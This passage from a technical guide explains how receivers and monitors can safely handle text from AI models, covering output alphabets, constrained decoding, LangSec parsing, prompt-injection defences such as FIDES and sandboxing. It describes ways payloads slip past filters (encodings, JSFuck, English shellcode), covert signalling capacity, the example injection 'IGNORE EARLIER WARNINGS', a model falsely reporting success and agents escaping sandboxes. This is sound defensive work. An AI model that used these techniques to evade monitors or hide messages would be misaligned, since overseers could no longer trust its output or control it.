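The single-character (8-bit) forms of terminal escape codes do not contain the byte 1B. Leadbeater found in 2023 that kitty, WezTerm and terminals based on the VTE library, such as GNOME Terminal, accepted these forms by default. In those terminals, `⟨U+009B⟩32m` turned text green just as `⟨ESC⟩[32m` did, and a filter for 1B would have missed it. He advises against using such terminals for untrusted text and asks developers to drop the 8-bit codes because hardly anyone needs them.

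The corrected tracing library escapes both ESC and the single characters, which is safer when a logger's developers can't know which terminal the reader will use.

The filter must check decoded characters rather than bytes. Removing every byte in the 8-bit control range, 80 to 9F, would corrupt ordinary French, since the letter É is C3 89 in UTF-8. The terminal must also use the same encoding as the filter. The letter Û is C3 9B in UTF-8, and a terminal set to an older single-byte encoding may interpret the 9B as the start of a CSI sequence.

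## Narrowing the output alphabet

A filter that blocks a list of dangerous characters fails when the list is missing one. For example, a filter that blocks only ESC misses the 8-bit control codes. An allow-list permits only the characters on it, so it also blocks dangerous characters that its author didn't think of. The permitted characters are the model's *output alphabet*. A smaller alphabet contains fewer metacharacters and reduces the number of messages the model can send.

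### Counting the possible messages

If an alphabet has k characters, each position in a message has k possible values, so there are kⁿ messages of length n. With two symbols and three positions there are 2³ = 8 messages, and picking one of them takes three yes-or-no choices, or three bits. In general, a message carries at most

log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂(k) bits.

The status message `Backup "nightly" finished: 0 errors` has 35 characters. The table gives the capacity of a message of that length in five alphabets. The last column gives the length a message in each alphabet would need to match the capacity of 35 printable ASCII characters.

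| Alphabet | Characters | Bits per character | Bits in 35 characters | Length needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Unicode scalar values | 1,112,064 | 20.08 | 703 | 12 |
| Printable ASCII | 95 | 6.57 | 230 | 35 |
| Capitals, digits and space | 37 | 5.21 | 182 | 45 |
| Digits | 10 | 3.32 | 116 | 70 |
| Two symbols | 2 | 1 | 35 | 230 |

These are upper limits. Ordinary prose carries much less, and most Unicode scalar values (all code points except the surrogates) have no assigned character yet. Allowing shorter messages adds less than one bit.

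A small alphabet alone does little to limit capacity, because the sender can write a longer message. Cutting the alphabet from 95 characters to two makes a message less than seven times as long. An operator who wants to limit how much a model can send must also set a maximum length.

### Which exploits each alphabet stops

The next table compares the same alphabets with the main classes of exploit. It takes the two symbols to be 0 and 1.

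| Exploit class | Characters it needs | Unicode | 95 | 37 | 10 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | ESC, codes 128 to 159, backspace, carriage return | possible | no | no | no | no |
| Normalisation | anything outside ASCII | possible | no | no | no | no |
| Interpolation | `$`, `{` and `}`, or `%` in C | possible | possible | no | no | no |
| JSON string | quotation mark, backslash | possible | possible | no | no | no |
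| Web page | `<`, `&` | possible | possible | no | no | no |

Printable ASCII contains no control characters, so the text can't contain terminal escape sequences or start a new line in a log. Unicode normalisation also leaves it unchanged. Cutting the alphabet from 95 characters to 37 removes all punctuation, which rules out the other three classes of exploit and reduces capacity by only 1.4 bits per character.

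The table holds only if every consumer reads the characters as written. A later decoding step can reintroduce the problems in the first two rows, for example when a JSON parser decodes `\u001b` or `\uff04` (the full-width dollar sign).

Narrowing the alphabet from 37 characters to ten digits removes no further class in the table, but it does remove words. Words alone are enough to form a command if a program runs the whole message as one. `SELECT NAME FROM USERS` is a complete SQL query, and `VER` makes a Windows command prompt print its version number. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that a method for enforcing output formats could also help someone generate valid but malicious database queries and tool calls.

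Output restricted to digits can still cause trouble if a program reads it as a number. `0012` becomes 12, and converting a very long number can take so much processor time that Python by default limits text-to-integer conversion to 4,300 digits. If capital letters are also allowed, the output can include `1E400`, a valid JSON number that Python reads as infinity.

### Masking tokens during sampling

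The sampler can enforce an alphabet, usually through constrained decoding. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes it, a program checks whether each token in the vocabulary could be added to the text so far without breaking the constraint. It gives every token that fails a probability of zero, and the sampler chooses among the rest.

Suppose a model is about to report on a backup and gives `ok` a probability of 75%, `OK` 20% and `BAD` 5%. If the alphabet has no lower-case letters, only the last two survive. Together they hold Z = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 of the probability, and the sampler divides by Z to make the total 1 again:

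- `OK`: 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%
- `BAD`: 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%

An alphabet is among the easiest rules to enforce this way. Whether a token is allowed depends only on its own characters, not on the preceding text, so the program can compute the mask once and use it at every step. The developer also has to allow the token that ends the message, or the model could never stop. If the alphabet is a subset of ASCII, the program doesn't have to handle characters split across tokens.

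Masking can change what a message means. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is about to write `89,000`. If the rule forbids the comma, the model may write `890000` instead, which contains only digits, as required, but is ten times too large.

### Why the receiver must check as well

The receiver can also enforce the alphabet, by rejecting any message that breaks the rule. This check is needed because constrained decoding does not always work, and Geng and colleagues found many gaps when they tested four open-source engines on the official test suite for JSON Schema, a language for describing what a JSON document may contain. The suite covers 45 features. For each engine, the table shows the number of features for which it let through invalid output at least once, and the number for which it failed to process a schema.

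| Engine | Let invalid output through | Failed to process a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1 | 25 |
| Llamacpp | 7 | 37 |
| Outlines | 8 | 42 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 3 |

Llamacpp and Outlines look better in the first column than they should, because an engine cannot incorrectly enforce a schema it rejects. The tests date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since.

Engines that constrain a model's output do better on simple rules. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) tested XGrammar with lists of permitted names, and the engine accepted all 90 valid strings and rejected all 772 invalid ones. The paper's security proof still has to assume that the engine follows the rule on untested strings. An output alphabet is about as simple as a list of names, so mistakes in the engine are probably not the main danger.

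A more likely failure is that the mask never runs, or stops before the output is complete. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a product may use one program for free text and another for constrained output, so a wrong setting could send a request to the unconstrained one. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) reports that how strictly commercial services enforce a schema varies by vendor and version. AWS warns that if a response reaches its token limit, the service returns incomplete JSON even with structured outputs switched on. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs* promises valid output through constrained decoding, but the company's Python and TypeScript libraries validate the response again when it arrives.

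A monitor also can't rely on the sampler's mask, because the sampler runs on the sending machine. Anyone who takes over that machine can turn the mask off, and a flaw like the `eval()` call in vLLM might let a model's own text do so. The receiver gets only the characters, which don't show how the sender chose them.

LangSec, a research programme on the security of input handling, has the slogan "Full Recognition Before Processing", meaning that a program should establish that its whole input is valid before acting on any of it. For a fixed alphabet, this means checking the length and then each byte. LangSec researchers also argue that input-handling code is easier to reason about when it needs less computing power, and this check needs hardly any. If one byte is wrong, the receiver should reject the whole message, because deleting the bad byte could join the text on either side of it into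 a forbidden word, as in the `shutdown` example.

### Small alphabets that still carry code

Any text can be encoded in a smaller alphabet, so restricting the output alphabet can't prevent a payload from arriving that way. The table shows four ways to write `⟨ESC⟩[32m`, the sequence for green text.

| Encoding | Characters used | Encoded sequence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 64, and `=` as padding | `G1szMm0=` | 8 |
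| Hexadecimal | 16 | `1B5B33326D` | 10 |
| Decimal codes | 10 | `027091051050109` | 15 |
| Binary | 2 | `00011011` and 32 more digits | 40 |

The last three can be written using only capitals, digits and spaces. None of them does anything in a terminal until another program decodes it. An operator who relies on a small alphabet therefore has to know whether any later program decodes its input. The decoder can be a model, as in the attack on DeepSeek's chat page.

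Sometimes no decoder is necessary. JavaScript programs can consist entirely of the six characters `[`, `]`, `(`, `)`, `!` and `+`, because the language readily converts values from one type to another:

| Expression | Value |
|---|---|
| `[]` | an empty list |
| `![]` | false |
| `+[]` | the number 0 |
| `![]+[]` | the text `false` |
| `(![]+[])[+[]]` | its first letter, `f` |

Similar expressions produce other letters, which can spell the names of functions. A translator called JSFuck can rewrite any script this way, though the result is very long. In the body of a web page, the browser just displays the six characters as punctuation. They are dangerous only if an application already runs the model's text as a script, and a filter that removes letters and quotation marks does not protect such an application.

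Machine code can also look like ordinary text because many of the bytes that stand for letters are valid processor instructions. On the x86 processors in most PCs, the bytes of `Shake Shake Shake!` are six instructions that put values in memory. Mason, Small and colleagues (2009) used this overlap in *English Shellcode* to automatically convert arbitrary machine code into text that resembles English prose.

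No instruction made of English letters can add numbers or repeat a step. The researchers' text therefore starts by changing some of its own bytes into the missing instructions, then unpacks the rest of the program. To find suitable words, they trained a statistical model of word sequences on about 15,000 Wikipedia articles and 27,000 books. They ran each candidate text to see what it did and kept the 20,000 best at each step. The search usually took less than an hour.

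One sample is 2,054 bytes long and does nothing except end the program that runs it. It begins with a sentence about economic activity that soon drifts to Star Trek and the Ed Sullivan Show. A person would notice that it makes no sense, but a filter that allows letters, spaces and common punctuation would let it through. According to Mason and colleagues, the security-testing toolkit Metasploit already had encoders that wrote machine code in letters and digits alone. The encoders' output is mostly capitals and digits, so even the 37-character alphabet may not rule out such code.

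This text can only run if a separate flaw, typically a memory error, makes the processor jump to it. The text must also be in executable memory, and modern operating systems normally don't allow data to be executed. A limit of 200 characters per message would also have stopped the sample, which is 2,054 bytes of strange English.

The number of characters in an alphabet is a poor guide to its safety. An attacker can write programs that run in a browser using only six punctuation marks, but not using only the ten digits. Safety depends on which characters the alphabet contains, how the rules allow them to combine, how long a message can be, and what the receiving systems decode or run.

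### Fixed codes and enumerated values

A grammar limits how characters can combine. Suppose the nightly report must have the form `BACKUP NIGHTLY OK ERRORS 000`, where the model can change only `OK` to `FAILED` and fill in the three digits. This allows 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 possible messages, which carry about 11 bits. In the same alphabet, 28 characters of free text could carry 146 bits.

The fixed words carry no information for the receiver, so the sender can leave them out. In a fixed-length code, the report might be `0000`, where the first digit is 0 for success or 1 for failure and the other three give the number of errors. The receiver looks up the meaning and writes the sentence itself. The log can then contain `Backup "nightly" finished: 0 errors` again, including the quotation marks, because the receiver's programmer wrote them.

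Fixed lengths also let the receiver find where each field ends, so the format needs no quotation marks or commas that the model's text could imitate. If a message is cut short, its length is wrong and the receiver rejects it. To keep any leading zeros, the receiver should treat the code as text until after checking it.

An enumerated value works the same way with a list of named choices, such as `DISK FULL`, `NETWORK DOWN` and `OTHER`. A choice among m values carries log₂(m) bits, so even a list of 1,000 causes would add only 10 bits.

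Even at 11 bits a night, the backup reports could carry about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, in a year. Eleven nights would be enough to send the 15 characters of `${java:version}` at eight bits each. The string would be harmless unless a program joined the codes together and decoded them as text. These figures leave out anything the sender could signal by choosing when to send a message.

### Typed outputs in agent designs

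Designers of AI agents limit the output of one model mainly to protect another model that reads it. A small alphabet does little to protect the second model, because capital letters and spaces are enough to write `IGNORE EARLIER WARNINGS`. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

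*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that takes a similar approach. A planner model chooses what to do, and it can have a second, quarantined model with no tools read untrusted text. The quarantined model must answer in a type that the planner specifies, and constrained decoding enforces this.

FIDES ranks types by how much information they can hold. A Boolean, which is either true or false, comes below a choice from a list, which comes below free text. An operator can then allow a Boolean from an untrusted email to influence an action, because it gives the sender of the email only one bit of influence. For a request to add any meeting mentioned in the latest emails to a calendar, the steps are:

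1. The planner fetches the emails but stores their text in a variable without reading it.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and gets a Boolean.
3. If the answer is true, it asks the quarantined model to put the meeting's details in a second variable.
4. It passes that variable to the calendar, again without reading it.

A typed output protects only the program that receives it. The planner receives one bit, but the calendar still receives text that an outsider may have written. If the calendar displays the meeting's title on a web page, it has to escape the title like any other untrusted text.

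With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner, with policies enforced and GPT-4o as the model.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows whole numbers and decimals as well as Booleans and lists of choices. The paper's shopping agent never reads customer reviews. A quarantined model turns each review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. That gives 11 × 11 = 121 possible results, or just under 7 bits per review.

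An instruction hidden in a review misled the unprotected shopping agent in 31.7% of cases and the protected one in none. The protection also cut the success rate of a similar attack on a calendar agent from 63% to zero. Neither agent became less useful. The share of successful purchases was 22.4% with the protection and 21.8% without it, and the share of successful meetings was 91% with it and 90% without.

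Jacob and colleagues' argument that a number can't contain an instruction holds for a number from 0 to 10, but not for a whole number without an upper limit, which can encode any text, as the decimal version of the colour sequence does. The researchers limit the length of lists so that nobody can spell out a message one value at a time. Setting a range for each number likewise prevents someone from encoding a message in a single value.

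Restricting a value's type also doesn't ensure that the value is true. A dishonest reviewer may get the quarantined model to give a good product a score of 0, and Jacob and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. In the backup example, a model could send `0000` after a failed backup, and the message would pass every check.

Newer designs such as *SPA* (2026) keep the same arrangement. *SPA* also instructs the quarantined model to return an explicit failure value, if the schema has one, when it can't complete the task. Without such a value, constrained decoding would force the model to choose a wrong answer.

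### CBCL, a message language with a fixed grammar

Four digits are enough for a nightly report but not for exchanging orders or negotiating a delivery. *CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026), which appeared at the LangSec (2026) workshop in May, proposes a Common Business Communication Language for programs that do such tasks. A typical message is `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`, where `tell` is one of eight built-in message types.

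CBCL has a deterministic context-free grammar. A parser can read a message from left to right, using a stack to track open brackets, and each valid message has exactly one structure. Correct parsers therefore produce the same structure for a given message, unlike CouchDB's two JSON parsers, which handled duplicate keys differently. O'Connor acknowledges that correct CBCL parsers may still handle Unicode differently.

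Programs can extend the language by sending each other *dialects*, which define new message types as templates built from existing ones. Before installing a dialect, the receiver checks three rules:

- **No recursion:** a template can't refer to itself, directly or through other templates.
- **Limited resources:** nesting can be at most 64 levels deep, expanded text at most 8,192 characters long, and verification can take at most one second.
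- **Protected core:** a dialect can't redefine the eight built-in types.

The first rule would have excluded the kind of loop that crashed Log4j. O'Connor used the proof checker Lean to verify 176 theorems about CBCL. The theorems establish that the parser accepts exactly the valid messages and that installing a dialect keeps the language in the same class of grammars. A separate Rust implementation, which O'Connor tests against the verified parser, processes a simple message in under 400 nanoseconds on a laptop-class chip, so strict checking needn't slow a system down.

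The grammar can't express rules in which one field depends on another, such as a checksum or a requirement that a reply refer to an earlier message. The receiving application has to check those itself.

CBCL controls the structure of a message but not the meaning of quoted text. A `tell` message could presumably carry `${java:version}` as its text, and a vulnerable copy of Log4j would evaluate the expression if the receiving program logged it. O'Connor's guarantees cover the parser and the template system, not downstream tools. O'Connor also argues that a CBCL parser never confuses instructions with data, because the two have different syntax. However, a language model that reads the quoted text can still follow an instruction in it.

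### The cost in accuracy, explanation and evidence

Earlier studies reported that constrained decoding makes models less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, trace most of that loss to differences in the prompts and output formats compared in those studies. They tested open models on arithmetic, competition mathematics and letter puzzles. When the prompt and format were the same, constrained decoding did at least as well as unconstrained decoding.

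The proof uses the same division by Z as the backup example. If the mask keeps the correct answer and removes some wrong ones, the correct answer's probability can only rise, as it did for `OK`. The proof assumes that the model's reasoning is the same with and without the mask and that the rule permits the correct answer. If a backup fails for a reason that isn't on the list, and the list has no `OTHER`, the model can't report it correctly.

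*CRANE* (2025) shows mathematically that a grammar permitting only a short final answer limits which problems a model can solve, because the model can't write out intermediate steps. Developers can let the model reason in free text and constrain only the answer, but they then have to keep the reasoning on the sending side, or the receiver will be handling arbitrary text again. This is a drawback if the receiver is monitoring the model, because the reasoning may be the most useful part of the output.

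Jacob and colleagues' third experiment gives an idea of how much removing a written explanation can reduce an agent's performance. Their bug-fixing agent, which used GPT-5.2, normally read a written bug report. The protected version received only a bug category, an estimate of the size of the repair, and a list of file and line numbers with the role of each passage. The success rate of a hidden instruction fell from 98.9% to zero, but the agent fixed only 45.0% of the 180 bugs instead of 68.3%, a loss of 42 repairs. The researchers attribute the drop to the fact that natural-language context is important in real bug reports. An operator who had only a four-digit code to explain a failed backup would probably have similar difficulty.

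Even a modest limit on the alphabet removes detail. In the 37-character alphabet, Fred's Pizza becomes `FREDS PIZZA`, and the file names `Report` and `report` become identical. The log can't reproduce an error message exactly or include a name written in Chinese.

Masking also hides attempted exploits. If a model would have written ESC, the mask makes it write something else, and nothing unusual appears in the log. A receiver that rejects messages can at least count them. The sampler could provide similar evidence by recording Z, the share of probability the mask left in place, and sending it as a number with a fixed range. A very low Z means that the model was likely to write something outside the alphabet without the mask. It doesn't prove an attack. In the backup example, Z was only 0.25 because the model preferred lower-case letters.

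An operator can keep some of the detail for investigators by sending only the code across the link and storing the full text on the sending machine. This works for ordinary faults, but someone who has taken over that machine can change the stored text before anyone reads it.

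## Checking, encoding and isolating text at the receiver

A receiver can check a four-digit code with a short program. Most operators want fuller messages, and some need the model's exact words. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a theory of how to check such messages. It works well for messages with a fixed structure but helps less with free text, where the receiver depends mainly on encoding the text correctly and limiting what a faulty program can do.

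### Treating messages as a formal language

In the theory of computation, a formal language is a set of strings. The 2,000 possible reports of the form `BACKUP NIGHTLY OK ERRORS 000` make up one formal language, and all valid JSON texts make up another. LangSec treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language. The code that checks them is called the *recogniser*, and it should accept every string in the language and reject everything else. The program acts on a message only after the recogniser has accepted all of it.

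Some languages need more powerful recognisers than others. A regular expression can recognise the backup reports using a fixed amount of memory, whereas nested brackets need a stack to track which are open. Length fields are harder to recognise. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith's *Seventy Years of Parsing* gives the example of a number followed by that many letters, so that `3aaa` is valid and `2aaa` is not. Many real formats contain such fields, but the classic types of grammar don't handle them.

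If a format can contain whole programs, and its validity depends on what those programs do, no recogniser can always give the right answer. Adding more checks doesn't solve this, so the designer has to simplify the format.

### Insufficient recognition and parser differentials

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, divides input-handling flaws into two patterns. In one of them, *insufficient recognition*, the checks don't establish everything the rest of the program assumes. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is a well-known example. One type of message contained data and a number giving the data's length, and OpenSSL sent the data back without checking that number. If the number was too large, OpenSSL also sent back whatever came next in its memory. A receiver behind a one-way link can't leak data this way because it sends no replies, but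 a similar missing check can let a message overwrite memory.

Programs often fail to recognise bad input because their checks are scattered through the code that acts on it. LangSec researchers call this *shotgun parsing*. Suppose a log collector adds a backup to its list of successes and then finds that the message's error count isn't a number. If the collector rejects the message at that point, the false success stays on the list.

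Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 flaws reported in OpenSSL between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that better input handling and format design would have prevented 35 of them (74.5%). They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input instead of rejecting it. The estimate is rough because it covers one library and relies on the judgement of researchers who advocate the method.

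The second pattern is the parser differential, which CouchDB's duplicate keys illustrated earlier. Android had a similar problem with its app packages, which are ZIP files. A Java program verified the package's signature and a C++ program installed its contents, but the two could read different contents from the same file, so an attacker could install files that the Java program had never verified. Android's developers eventually used the same parser for both steps.

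### Why parser equivalence is hard to prove

Suppose two teams write parsers for the same format and want to know whether both accept exactly the same messages. A computer can try every possible string, shortest first, until it finds one that only one parser accepts, but the search will never end if no such string exists.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether both define the same language. These grammars can describe nested structures. Momot and colleagues consider this undecidability a leading cause of parser differentials. An algorithm does exist for deterministic context-free grammars, the narrower class that CBCL uses, and they recommend that formats stay within it. They concede that developers could hardly verify their programs this way in practice.

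The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of grammars, but somebody may still be able to prove that two specific parsers agree. A receiver with a length limit accepts only a finite number of messages, so a computer could in principle test them all. In practice there are too many, since printable ASCII alone allows about 10⁶⁹ strings of 35 characters.

Parsers that accept the same messages can still interpret them differently. Both of CouchDB's parsers accepted the account with two lists of roles, but they used different lists, which caused the flaw. The format's specification therefore has to define what each message means, for example by forbidding duplicate keys. Parsing the message once and passing the result to every later program is safer still, because no second parser reads the original.

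### DARPA's advice on building parsers

SafeDocs was a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, on handling electronic documents safely. Bratus applies its lessons to military sensor systems in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, but most of the advice also suits a log collector.

Bratus warns against treating metadata as harmless, because some program will eventually process it, if only to display it. He cites Log4Shell and Unicode injection as proof. In the backup example, metadata might include the job's name, the model's name and the time of the message. If a collector checks the message but copies the job's name straight into the log, an exploit in the name bypasses the check.

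He also advises developers to write a machine-readable model of the format and generate the parser from it. The model should describe every byte and any relationships between fields. If a report has the status `OK` but lists 17 errors, each field may be valid on its own, but the two contradict each other, so the parser should reject the report before other code uses either field.

SafeDocs produced several tools for building parsers, including DaeDaLus and Hammer. DaeDaLus turns a description of a format into a parser in C++ or Haskell. Hammer is a C library, also usable from Python and other languages, that lets programmers write code with the same structure as the grammar. If the sender and receiver generate their code from the same model of the format, they should interpret every message the same way. However, a mistake in that model or in the generator affects both sides, and comparing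 their results won't reveal it. Bratus gives no figures for how many flaws generated parsers avoid.

A receiver needs a careful parser even when messages are digitally signed. Bratus points out that a receiver usually has to parse a message to find its signature, so a parser flaw can take effect before the receiver checks the signature. A signature also shows only who sent the message, so if the model's server signs everything the model writes, a payload will have a valid signature too.

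### Rejecting, escaping and stripping

Bratus calls "input sanitisation" an anti-pattern, meaning a common practice that developers should avoid. He defines it as scanning input for known bad sequences and changing them into something that seems harmless. He objects that validity usually depends on the whole message, so a program can't establish it by looking for a few bad bytes.

Deleting text can also join the remaining text into a forbidden word, as in the `shutdown` example. It can also recreate the deleted text. For example, a filter that removes the bold marker `<b>` turns `<<b>b>` into `<b>`. Momot and colleagues therefore advise that programs reject invalid input rather than try to repair it.

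Official advice differs on which input to sanitise. The UK Department for Education's standard *Processing User Input* tells developers to accept only input with the expected characters, length and pattern, and to sanitise all input, whatever the source. OWASP's *Unstructured data is sanitized to enforce safety measures* calls for sanitising only unstructured data.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several methods. Unlike deleting suspicious sequences, escaping every metacharacter for a known consumer follows that consumer's complete rules and preserves all the text.

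| Method | Adequate when | Inadequate when |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole message | valid messages have a fixed form | valid messages may contain any text |
| Escape metacharacters | the next consumer is known and has clear escaping rules | another program decodes the text first |
| Delete single characters | the text is only for display and its exact wording doesn't matter | investigators need to know what the model wrote |
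| Delete sequences | almost never by itself | the remaining text can form a new sequence |

LangSec's method does little for free text, because a recogniser that accepts any printable sentence must also accept `${java:version}`. Such a check will not protect a vulnerable copy of Log4j, so the operator has to upgrade it.

OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* (2018) warns that attackers can evade lists of known bad strings but notes that such lists help detect obvious attacks. A monitor can use such a list to flag messages that contain known attack strings, while leaving the messages unchanged.

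Programmers also have to make sure text doesn't accidentally skip the check. *Secure input handling*, a set of notes by the computer scientist Erik Poll, recommends using types instead of plain strings. A programmer might give checked messages the type `CheckedReport` and write the logging function to accept only that type. The compiler then reports an error if anyone passes the function an ordinary string by mistake.

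Text can also easily bypass the check through error messages. A parser may reject a message and then log all of it, as vLLM's tool-call parser can when its pattern matching times out. The error should instead give the position and code of the bad character, which the receiver can report without copying any text from the message.

### The order of operations

The receiver should limit a message's length, decode it, normalise it, validate it, store it, and encode it separately for each viewer. Suppose the backup company receives this record, in which `\uff1a` is the JSON escape for a full-width colon:

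```
{"text": "Backup \"nightly\" finished\uff1a 0 errors"}
```

| Step | What the receiver does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the length | rejects anything over 200 bytes | accepts 54 bytes |
| Decode | reads the bytes as UTF-8, then parses the JSON | `Backup "nightly" finished： 0 errors` |
| Normalise | applies NFKC and checks the length again | `Backup "nightly" finished: 0 errors` |
| Validate | compares the whole text with a pattern | accepts it |
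| Store | saves the validated text | the same 35 characters |
| Encode for a web page | escapes the quotation marks | `Backup &quot;nightly&quot; finished: 0 errors` |
| Encode for a terminal | escapes any control characters | no change, because there are none |

The pattern in the fourth step could be:

```
Backup "[a-z]{1,20}" finished: [0-9]{1,4} errors
```

This pattern allows a job name of up to 20 lower-case letters and an error count of up to four digits. The program must match the pattern against the whole text. Python's `re.search` accepts any message that contains a valid report. Adding `$` to mark the end is not quite enough, because `$` also matches just before a final newline. `re.fullmatch` avoids both problems.

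"Decode once" means once for each layer of encoding that the format defines. If the model writes its answer as JSON inside a JSON response, the receiver has to parse twice and validate afterwards. It shouldn't keep decoding until the text stops changing. In a web address, for example, `%2541` decodes to `%41`, which is correct if the sender meant to show how the letter A is encoded. A second decoding would turn it into `A`.

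Normalisation changes the message, but it doesn't conflict with the advice not to repair invalid input, because it applies one published conversion to every message before the validator checks the result. Momot and colleagues likewise recommend converting input to a standard form and validating it as separate steps. If the format only needs ASCII, the receiver can skip normalisation and reject all other characters, including the full-width colon.

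The receiver should store plain text and encode it only for display. If it stored `&quot;` in place of each quotation mark, a terminal would show those six characters. A web page that correctly escaped the stored text would show them too, because it would turn the `&` into `&amp;`. A programmer might then fix the display by switching off escaping, which would expose the page to cross-site scripting.

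If the model puts an ESC before the job's name, the JSON carries it as `\u001b` and decoding restores it. But the pattern requires a quotation mark in that position, so the receiver rejects the message.

### Filtering text that arrives in fragments

Serving software can send a model's text in fragments while the model is still writing. If a filter checks each fragment separately, it can miss a sequence that starts in one and ends in the next. Suppose the filter rejects `${` and receives:

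| Fragment | Text | Contains `${` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Backup finished on $` | no |
| 2 | `{java:version}` | no |
| Joined | `Backup finished on ${java:version}` | yes |

Both fragments pass the check, but if the application then joins them and logs the result, an old version of Log4j evaluates the expression. This can happen without an attacker, because the fragments may follow the boundaries between the model's tokens.

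Terminals have the same problem even if no program joins the text first. If one fragment ends with ESC and the next starts with `[32m`, the terminal processes them as a single colour command. A filter that removes only complete colour sequences from each fragment would miss it.

The filter can hold back the end of each fragment until the next one arrives. To find a fixed string of n characters, it has to hold back the last n − 1 characters, which is one for `${` and 11 for `java:version`. This doesn't work for patterns with no maximum length, such as nested lookups, because the reader may already have seen the beginning before the filter recognises the whole pattern.

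Decoding and normalisation also have to work across fragment boundaries. The letter É takes two bytes in UTF-8, and a program that decodes each fragment separately will produce replacement characters if a boundary falls between those bytes. If one fragment ends in e and the next begins with a combining acute accent, normalising each fragment separately with NFC won't combine them into é.

The simplest approach is to collect the whole message, up to the length limit, before checking it. The delay doesn't matter for a nightly report. A live chat page can escape each character as it arrives, since escaping a character doesn't depend on the surrounding text. The application can then run the full check before it stores the message.

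### Transform and verify at a one-way link

Some messages, such as a report in a word-processor format or free text in many scripts, are too complex for a simple check. Antivirus software is a poor way to check them on an isolated network. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a vendor's brochure, points out that such software depends on detecting malicious content and needs a connection to receive updates.

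Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) proposed a different design in its *Pattern for Safely Importing Data*. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, from a company that sells such systems, summarises it as "transform and verify". The design divides the work as follows:

1. On the sending side, a *transformer* reads the complex message and rewrites it in a much simpler format.
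2. A data diode carries the simple version across, with a protocol break.
3. A *verifier* checks that the simple version follows its format exactly and that its values make sense, and rejects anything else.
4. The receiving system uses the simple version or builds a new document from it.

The transformer is more exposed to attack because it has to parse whatever the sender wrote. If a payload takes it over, the attacker can make it send anything, but the verifier still accepts only the simple format. The verifier can be small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. Glasswall builds it as a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure for one task. The circuit has no operating system for a payload to take over.

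A transformer for the backup reports could produce the four-digit code from the previous section. For free text, it could draw the message as a black-and-white picture of 800 by 20 pixels, which has room for about 100 characters. At one bit per pixel, the picture takes

800 × 20 / 8 = 2,000 bytes.

If the sender draws the text as a 2,000-byte bitmap, the verifier only has to check the length, because every combination of bits is a valid picture. The viewer should draw the pixels directly, since a format such as PNG would need another complex parser. ESC can't reach the operator's terminal as a character, and if unusual Unicode text crashes the drawing program, the crash happens on the sending side.

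The operator can't search a picture for a word, though. Converting the picture back to text would allow searching, but it would also restore visible metacharacters such as the `${` in `${java:version}`. The picture can still mislead a reader, and its 16,000 bits leave plenty of room for a hidden message. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that gateways handling complex data can reduce the capacity of hidden channels but are unlikely to eliminate them.

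The NCSC published new guidance in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency is deprecating its original import and export patterns and will replace them over time. The new approach is a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between systems, and a transformer and a verifier would still fit into it. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) stresses that a single appliance between two networks is not enough. It assumes attackers can exploit unknown flaws and combine several of them, so an operator has to plan for any one component to fail.

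### Limiting the damage when a checker fails

The checker is itself a program that reads untrusted text. Everfox, a security vendor, warns that complex checks increase the risk that an attacker will find a flaw in how the checker handles unusual data and use it to take control.

Bratus particularly opposes hand-written parsers in C and C++, where a wrong assumption about length can corrupt memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python normally prevent this corruption, but they don't prevent a program from deliberately running text as code. Log4j, written in Java, and vLLM's tool-call parser, written in Python, both let outsiders run code without corrupting memory.

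A sandbox covers more cases. Lucas and colleagues argue that code that handles untrusted input should have strict limits on what it can do. The collector can start the parser as a separate process that receives one message, returns one record and exits. That process doesn't need access to the network (including DNS), passwords or other log entries. The operating system can stop it if it uses too much memory or runs for more than, say, two seconds.

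These limits would have contained several of the flaws described earlier. A parser without a network connection can't fetch a program through Log4j. The time limit would stop the regular expression that could occupy vLLM for minutes after two seconds, and the collector would lose one message and continue with the next.

The collector still has to check the returned record, because a payload that has taken over the parser can control what the parser returns. If the record has a few fixed-length fields, this check is as simple as the verifier's.

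In August 2026, the NCSC advised running higher-risk AI agents in sandboxes and, where possible, denying network connections by default, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also warned that agents may find weaknesses that let them escape the sandbox. A parser needs far fewer permissions than an agent, so its sandbox can be much stricter.

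If the parser crashes or times out, the collector should set the message aside and continue with the next one. It must not pass the message on unchecked.

### Keeping the original bytes

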